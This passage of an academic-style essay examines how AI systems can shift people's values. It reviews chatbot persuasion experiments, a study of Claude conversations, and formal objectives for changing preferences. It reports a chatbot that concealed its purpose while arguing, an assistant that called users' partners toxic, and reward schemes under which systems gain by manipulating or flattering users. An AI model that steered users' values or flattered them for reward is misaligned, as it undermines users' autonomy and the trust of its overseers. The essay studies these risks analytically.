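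Despite the paper's title, the experiment measured judgements of eight acts. A participant could decide that the manager had reasons for what he did and still value fairness as much as before. The chatbot had a small and inconsistent effect on how much punishment participants thought the acts deserved.

The experiment bears on legitimacy because the chatbot concealed its purpose and chose its side according to the participant's rating, so its arguments did not depend on which side was right. Koralus would call that rhetoric. Participants found this chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one, from which Teng and colleagues infer that participants were unaware of the influence. That inference is weak, because someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing with her and still like it.

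### Value priorities

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, came closer to measuring values themselves. They gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas. In one, a person must choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner is happy. After each dilemma, participants wrote advice and completed a questionnaire about their values. Before advising on the second dilemma, three groups of 50 discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while a fourth group read a fixed AI-written text about it. The researchers told the models not to recommend a decision or advocate any value.

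All three chat groups nevertheless shifted towards "personal focus", giving more weight to success and independence relative to tradition, security and the welfare of others. Compared with the group that only read, they moved by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations (d). Most of the shift came from participants giving personal success a higher priority, and their reported concern for others declined little. By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the difference between the groups was close to zero. The conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading, so extra time to think may explain part of the effect.

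The shift was in the priorities people reported while making a judgement. Rahman and colleagues distinguish these from a person's broader values, which usually change over years. Ammann's definition also requires a value change to show in how someone reasons and acts. The participants' advice echoed words and ideas from their own chats, but the researchers did not score which course of action it favoured, so we don't know whether the shift changed what anyone recommended.

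The participants did not set out to change their priorities, and how favourably they rated the AI did not predict how much those priorities shifted. But the shift disappeared on its own, so it is hard to call it an illegitimate value change. The danger is that someone may make a decision before the shift fades, such as accepting a job straight after the conversation, and find it hard to undo.

The experiment is also a limited test of Ammann's expectation that AI will make people's values more alike. The chat groups moved in the same direction on average, but the researchers detected no convergence on a common ranking of values. Participants in these groups did come to differ less in how strongly they favoured some values over others, but only by the third dilemma, after the average shift had faded.

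### What people ask of an assistant

Experiments like these last minutes or weeks and use topics researchers chose. *Who's in Charge?* covers about 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. An AI classifier sorted the conversations so that researchers did not have to read them. In some flagged conversations, users repeatedly asked whether they were in the wrong, and Claude called their partners toxic and told them to leave. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were severe cases of users letting Claude make moral judgements for them. Ammann's test is difficult to apply to such users, because a person who asks to be told what to value has chosen the process but given up directing it.

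These figures count conversations that could distort someone's values. The classifier counted a distortion as actual only if there was evidence that the user had adopted a value from the AI and later regretted or disowned it because of the AI's influence. The coding rules include a judgement about legitimacy, because they exclude "genuine moral learning", in which someone reflects on the AI's view and comes to feel that it represents their own values. The researchers found no actual distortions of value judgement, but they found users adopting false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and regretting actions they had taken under the AI's influence in 0.018%.

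The researchers acknowledge that there may have been cases they did not detect. The rule required the user to express regret in the same conversation, and many people who regret a conversation never go back to it. It could also miss people whose values an assistant had changed so thoroughly that they saw nothing to regret, a weakness it shares with Christman's test of whether someone would disown a trait. One of the listed signs of healthy development is that the user says "I've decided" rather than "you convinced me", but people also say "you convinced me" after fair arguments.

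In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions received a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trained its assistant on such ratings could reward it for giving moral verdicts without meaning to.

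## Can a test of legitimacy be written into an AI system's objective?

A user's ratings reflect the preferences she has when she gives them, and the system she is rating may already have changed those preferences. A company that wants to serve her has to decide whether to count the preferences she started with, the ones she has now or some others. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) expresses this choice mathematically and cites Ammann on the difficulty of specifying legitimate influence. It compares eight objectives that a designer might choose and finds that each one either leads the system to influence people in ways that seem wrong or makes it so cautious that it may do nothing.

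They start from the Markov decision process, the usual model in reinforcement learning, in which each action moves the world to a new state and the reward function scores the step. The best policy, or rule for choosing actions, is the one with the highest expected total score. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change. They write θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how she judges an action, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the system's actions can move her from one θ to another. The total score over H steps is

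Σ_t R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), for t from 0 to H − 1

Here s_t is the state of the world at step t and a_t is the system's action. The formula doesn't specify which θ to use at each step, and most of the eight objectives are different ways of choosing it.

A change in θ is not necessarily a value change in Ammann's sense. For example, someone who has just eaten breakfast stops wanting it, and software that infers her reward function from her behaviour might record this as a new θ. Carroll and colleagues would rather not count such cases, but they doubt that anyone can fully separate preferences from moods and beliefs.

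Sometimes the choice of θ doesn't matter, because one policy is best by every set of preferences the person could come to have. When there is no such policy, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous. The designer then has to choose which of the person's possible sets of preferences to favor.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Their main example is Bob, whose recommender can either show him conspiracy videos or do nothing at each step. The videos turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and he goes back to normal if the system then does nothing. Bob originally scores each showing at −100 and each step of inaction at +10, even for a future in which he has already become a conspiracy theorist. Once his preferences have changed, he scores each showing at +100 and each step of inaction at −100. The situation is normatively ambiguous because the original Bob wants the system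 never to show the videos, while the altered Bob wants it always to show them.

Suppose the designer scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. This is roughly how companies train recommenders with reinforcement learning, because a click reflects what the user wants at the time. The original Bob scores the first showing and the altered Bob scores the rest:

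| Steps ahead | Always show the videos | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | −100 + 100 = 0 | 20 |
| 3 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |

A system that plans one or two steps ahead leaves Bob alone, but one that plans three or more turns him into a conspiracy theorist. With the longer planning horizon, the objective creates an influence incentive, which means that every best policy changes Bob's preferences from what they would have been if the system had done nothing. This definition also covers side effects, which the commenter on Ammann's post distinguished from rewarded influence.

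Adding the scores assumes that the original Bob and the altered Bob use the same scale. A defender of real-time reward needs this assumption to argue that, if the scores are right, Bob is better off as a happy conspiracy theorist. But if the original Bob knew how the system would use his answers, he could change his score from −100 to −1,000. The altered Bob could exaggerate his enthusiasm in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

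Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which a system gets more total reward by influencing a person, even though she would prefer inaction both before and after her preferences change. Inaction scores 5 and influence 0 under her original preferences, and 25 and 20 under her altered ones. Doing nothing for three steps scores 15, but influencing her twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because her altered preferences give both options higher scores. This is a better argument against real-time reward than Bob's case, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of conspiracy theories.

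Shortening the horizon would protect Bob, but not everyone. A system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait even if it leaves the user disillusioned later, while one that looks further ahead may not. But longer horizons bring back the problem with Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove this for simple cases with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the system can get more reward per step on average after the change than it ever could without it, then with a long enough horizon, its best policy is to influence the user.

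### Scoring by the preferences Bob had, or would have had

If the system scores every step by Bob's initial preferences, showing him the videos three times scores −300 and three steps of inaction score 30, so the system leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when it first learns his preferences, the best policy is to show him the videos forever. If he later came to doubt the theories by chance, the system would lead him back to them. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. It is a version of Ammann's second danger, the blocking of legitimate change.

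Both dangers appear in their variant of *Overcooked*, a video game in which a person and a robot cook together. In this variant, the more often the player does a task, the more she enjoys it. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who likes carrying onions has more to enjoy. If she starts out liking only plates, a robot that maximises real-time reward has a reason to keep her away from the plates until she gives in and carries onions. A robot that maximises her initial preferences has a reason to stop her from ever putting an onion in a pot, even when it would help the team, in case she comes to like it.

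A third option is to score each step by the preferences Bob would have had at that point if the system had done nothing. This allows for preferences that change naturally. Bob's preferences would not have changed, so the system again leaves him alone.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, had already tried natural shifts as a standard, using simulated users. They trained a model on records of past interactions to predict, before deployment, how a new recommender would change users' preferences. They used a recommender that picked items at random to approximate having none. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning drove users' preferences towards a single point, and one that looked only one step ahead did so less. By the researchers' measure of unwanted shifts, the reinforcement learning recommender did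 35% worse than the one-step recommender, which did 40% worse than a recommender penalised for causing such shifts.

The penalty's success is not very surprising, since the researchers judged the recommender by much the same standard they had trained it to meet. It is more useful to know that the model predicted preference shifts almost as well as a method that was given the exact rules behind them. But the users were simulated with rules taken from earlier work, and real users may not follow those rules. The standard is also debatable. A random feed still influences people, and natural shifts are not always good, since people may drift into conspiracy theories without a recommender.

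### Derek, the reluctant poet

A system scored by someone's initial preferences can still have a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues show this with the example of Derek, adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he will dislike it, and each further step as a poet will score −10 by his new preferences.

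An assistant scored by Derek's initial preferences gets him to become a poet and then keeps encouraging him indefinitely, however miserable he is. By leading him into the life he wanted, it changes his preferences. Scoring the assistant by natural shifts, meaning the preferences Derek would have had without it, leads to the same result, since he would have gone on wanting to be a poet. An assistant scored by real-time reward, which failed in Bob's case, leaves Derek alone.

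The first push is not obviously wrong. Derek accepted that poetry might make him unhappy, and Callard's music student also starts something she doesn't yet enjoy. It is harder to defend the assistant working against Derek later, when he wants to stop. In Ammann's terms, the assistant undermines his ability to correct course, and it does so to follow his own earlier wishes.

The eight objectives compare as follows.

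| Objective | Whose preferences count | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each step | Rewards changing her into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Ignores her earlier objections, so converting Bob pays off even in one step |
| Initial reward | Those she had at the start | Can lock her in, or push her to change as it does Derek |
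| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her do better than she would have alone, and still pushes Derek |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at each step, provided the system doesn't alter their natural course | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those she has now, looking one step ahead | Allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
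| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and pursuing it can still change her |
| Unambiguously desirable | All those she could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Final reward matters because chatbot training resembles it. Companies commonly ask people to compare answers after reading them, and an answer can win by flattering the reader or hiding information. Carroll and colleagues note that the same training can also resemble myopic reward if each answer counts as a single step. Real training methods match the eight objectives only loosely, and the match depends on simplifying assumptions that Carroll and colleagues list at length.

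### Giving every self a veto

Carroll and colleagues designed the last objective to permit good influence without having to define it. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if every set of preferences the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

EU_θ is the expected total score under the preferences θ, and π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it cannot improve for one self without making it worse for another. The rule extends Pettigrew's suggestion that a nudge is acceptable if the person approves of it both beforehand and afterwards.

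The rule works well for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but both think staying stuck is worst, so the assistant may encourage either career. For Bob, the rule permits only inaction, because the original Bob would score even one showing below doing nothing, and his veto alone rules it out.

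Selves that only manipulation could produce also have a veto. Suppose Bob's recommender could also teach him to check sources. The conspiracy theorist he might become could object to the lessons, which would rule them out even if Bob never became that person. A designer could exclude selves that result from manipulation, but would need a test of legitimacy to identify them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if inaction is the only permissible policy, the designer should ask whether to build the system at all. That is reasonable advice about Bob's recommender, but it would also rule out tutors and therapists whose clients initially resist them.

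### The same numbers for Bob and Diana

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she has energy she wants them, even for times when she will be tired again. Diana has exactly the same scores as Bob, and the nudge changes her just as the videos change him. Many people would call the trainer's influence welcome and the recommender's unwelcome. If they are right about both, no rule based only on the scores and the transitions can judge both correctly.

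This seems to support Ammann, who wants to know how a change came about. But besides the process, the model also leaves out that exercise is usually good for people and that conspiracy theories are usually false. Someone who judges changes by their results could say that this is the only difference between the two cases. The two processes, as the model describes them, are much alike, since in both the system acts against what the person currently wants and succeeds every time.

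Ammann's position is more convincing if we keep the result fixed and vary the method. If the trainer got Diana off the couch by telling her her doctor had called with bad news, many people would object even though she ended up just as fit. They would object less to a reminder she could dismiss. So the method matters, though the example gives no reason to think it is the only thing that matters.

A designer could add the missing facts to the model. An objective can depend on everything that happens between the system and the person, so it could penalise lies or reward leaving Diana free to stop. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people score changes in their own preferences, which would allow Diana to approve of reminders and reject deception. Writing a test of legitimacy into an objective is therefore mathematically possible, but somebody has to define and measure a lie, or the freedom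 to stop, in every situation the system will meet. Diana's views about how she should change can also change, and the system might influence them.

Finley, who came to love jazz through recommended videos, shows how much the eight objectives leave out:

- Real-time and final reward would both allow the videos if Finley's new enthusiasm scored highly enough.
- Myopic reward would allow whichever video appealed to Finley most at that moment.
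- Initial reward would favour whatever Finley already liked, since Finley had no view about jazz.
- Natural shifts would give jazz credit only if Finley would have come to like it anyway, and the constrained version would forbid the system from creating the new taste.
- Privileged reward would depend on the designer's opinion of jazz.
- The unambiguously desirable rule would allow the videos if the earlier Finley really didn't mind, but not if they crowded out evenings of swimming that Finley cared about.

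None of them asks how hard it was for Finley to stop watching.

### Design proposals from 2025 and 2026

One response is to give AI systems a richer description of what people value. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that a ranking of someone's options doesn't record the reasons behind it. When someone puts her career before her relationships, the ranking looks the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. They propose "thick models of value", which would represent people's reasons and the connections between their values, and separate those values from addictions and passing fads. Such a model should also distinguish changes caused by outside pressure or manipulation from changes that come from reconsidering what is important and that the person would endorse on further reflection.

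In Finley's case, this would mean asking what Finley now sees in jazz. An answer about how musicians respond to each other would count in favour of the change, and compulsive viewing that Finley regretted would count against it. Such answers are more informative than a record of clicks, but manipulation could distort them, as it can in Christman's test.

Edelman and colleagues go further than Ammann because they want to identify progress as well as acceptable change. They complain that a ranking of preferences makes a society's rejection of slavery look like an arbitrary shift. The complaint is fair, but a model that could recognise progress would need some view about which reasons are good. Edelman and colleagues intend to leave people free to hold different values, and they concede that thick models are still mostly theoretical.

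Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, treat the way a person's preferences develop over time as something to regulate, as an engineer regulates a changing process. They want this development to be coherent, grounded in good information and endorsed on reflection, with limits on manipulation, and to leave people empowered when the future is uncertain. They also divide preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. For Finley, this separates a craving for one more video from a lasting commitment to music. A designer might let the recommender influence the craving more freely than the commitment, even though the craving is what makes it hard for Finley to stop watching.

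Their list is closer to Ammann's test than any of the eight objectives, but it relies heavily on "manipulation", one of the words a designer would most need to define. Their review of the psychological evidence also creates a problem for anyone who uses inaction as a baseline, because people's preferences depend partly on how someone asks about them. More people favour a medical treatment when a doctor describes it by its survival rate than by its death rate, even though the odds are the same. Every design also makes some choices easier than others, so there may be no neutral version of Finley's app to compare with the real one. Using a random feed, a chronological feed or no app at all as the baseline would lead to three different conclusions about Finley's natural preferences.

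AI companies also describe in ordinary language how they want their models to behave. Edelman and colleagues list one such public document, OpenAI's Model Spec, as an example of "values-as-text", which states values in words without committing to any account of what values are. They argue that vague principles fail in new contexts and then need constant patching.

Even a simple principle, such as following the user's instructions, becomes vague when the user changes. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. An assistant that respects her agency could defend following either instruction. It would matter whether she had reconsidered on her own or because the assistant had spent months soothing her worries about her health. Finley gave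 no instruction about jazz. An assistant told to respect its users' agency could reasonably mention a concert once, but it would have to judge for itself when repeated suggestions became a way of steering Finley.
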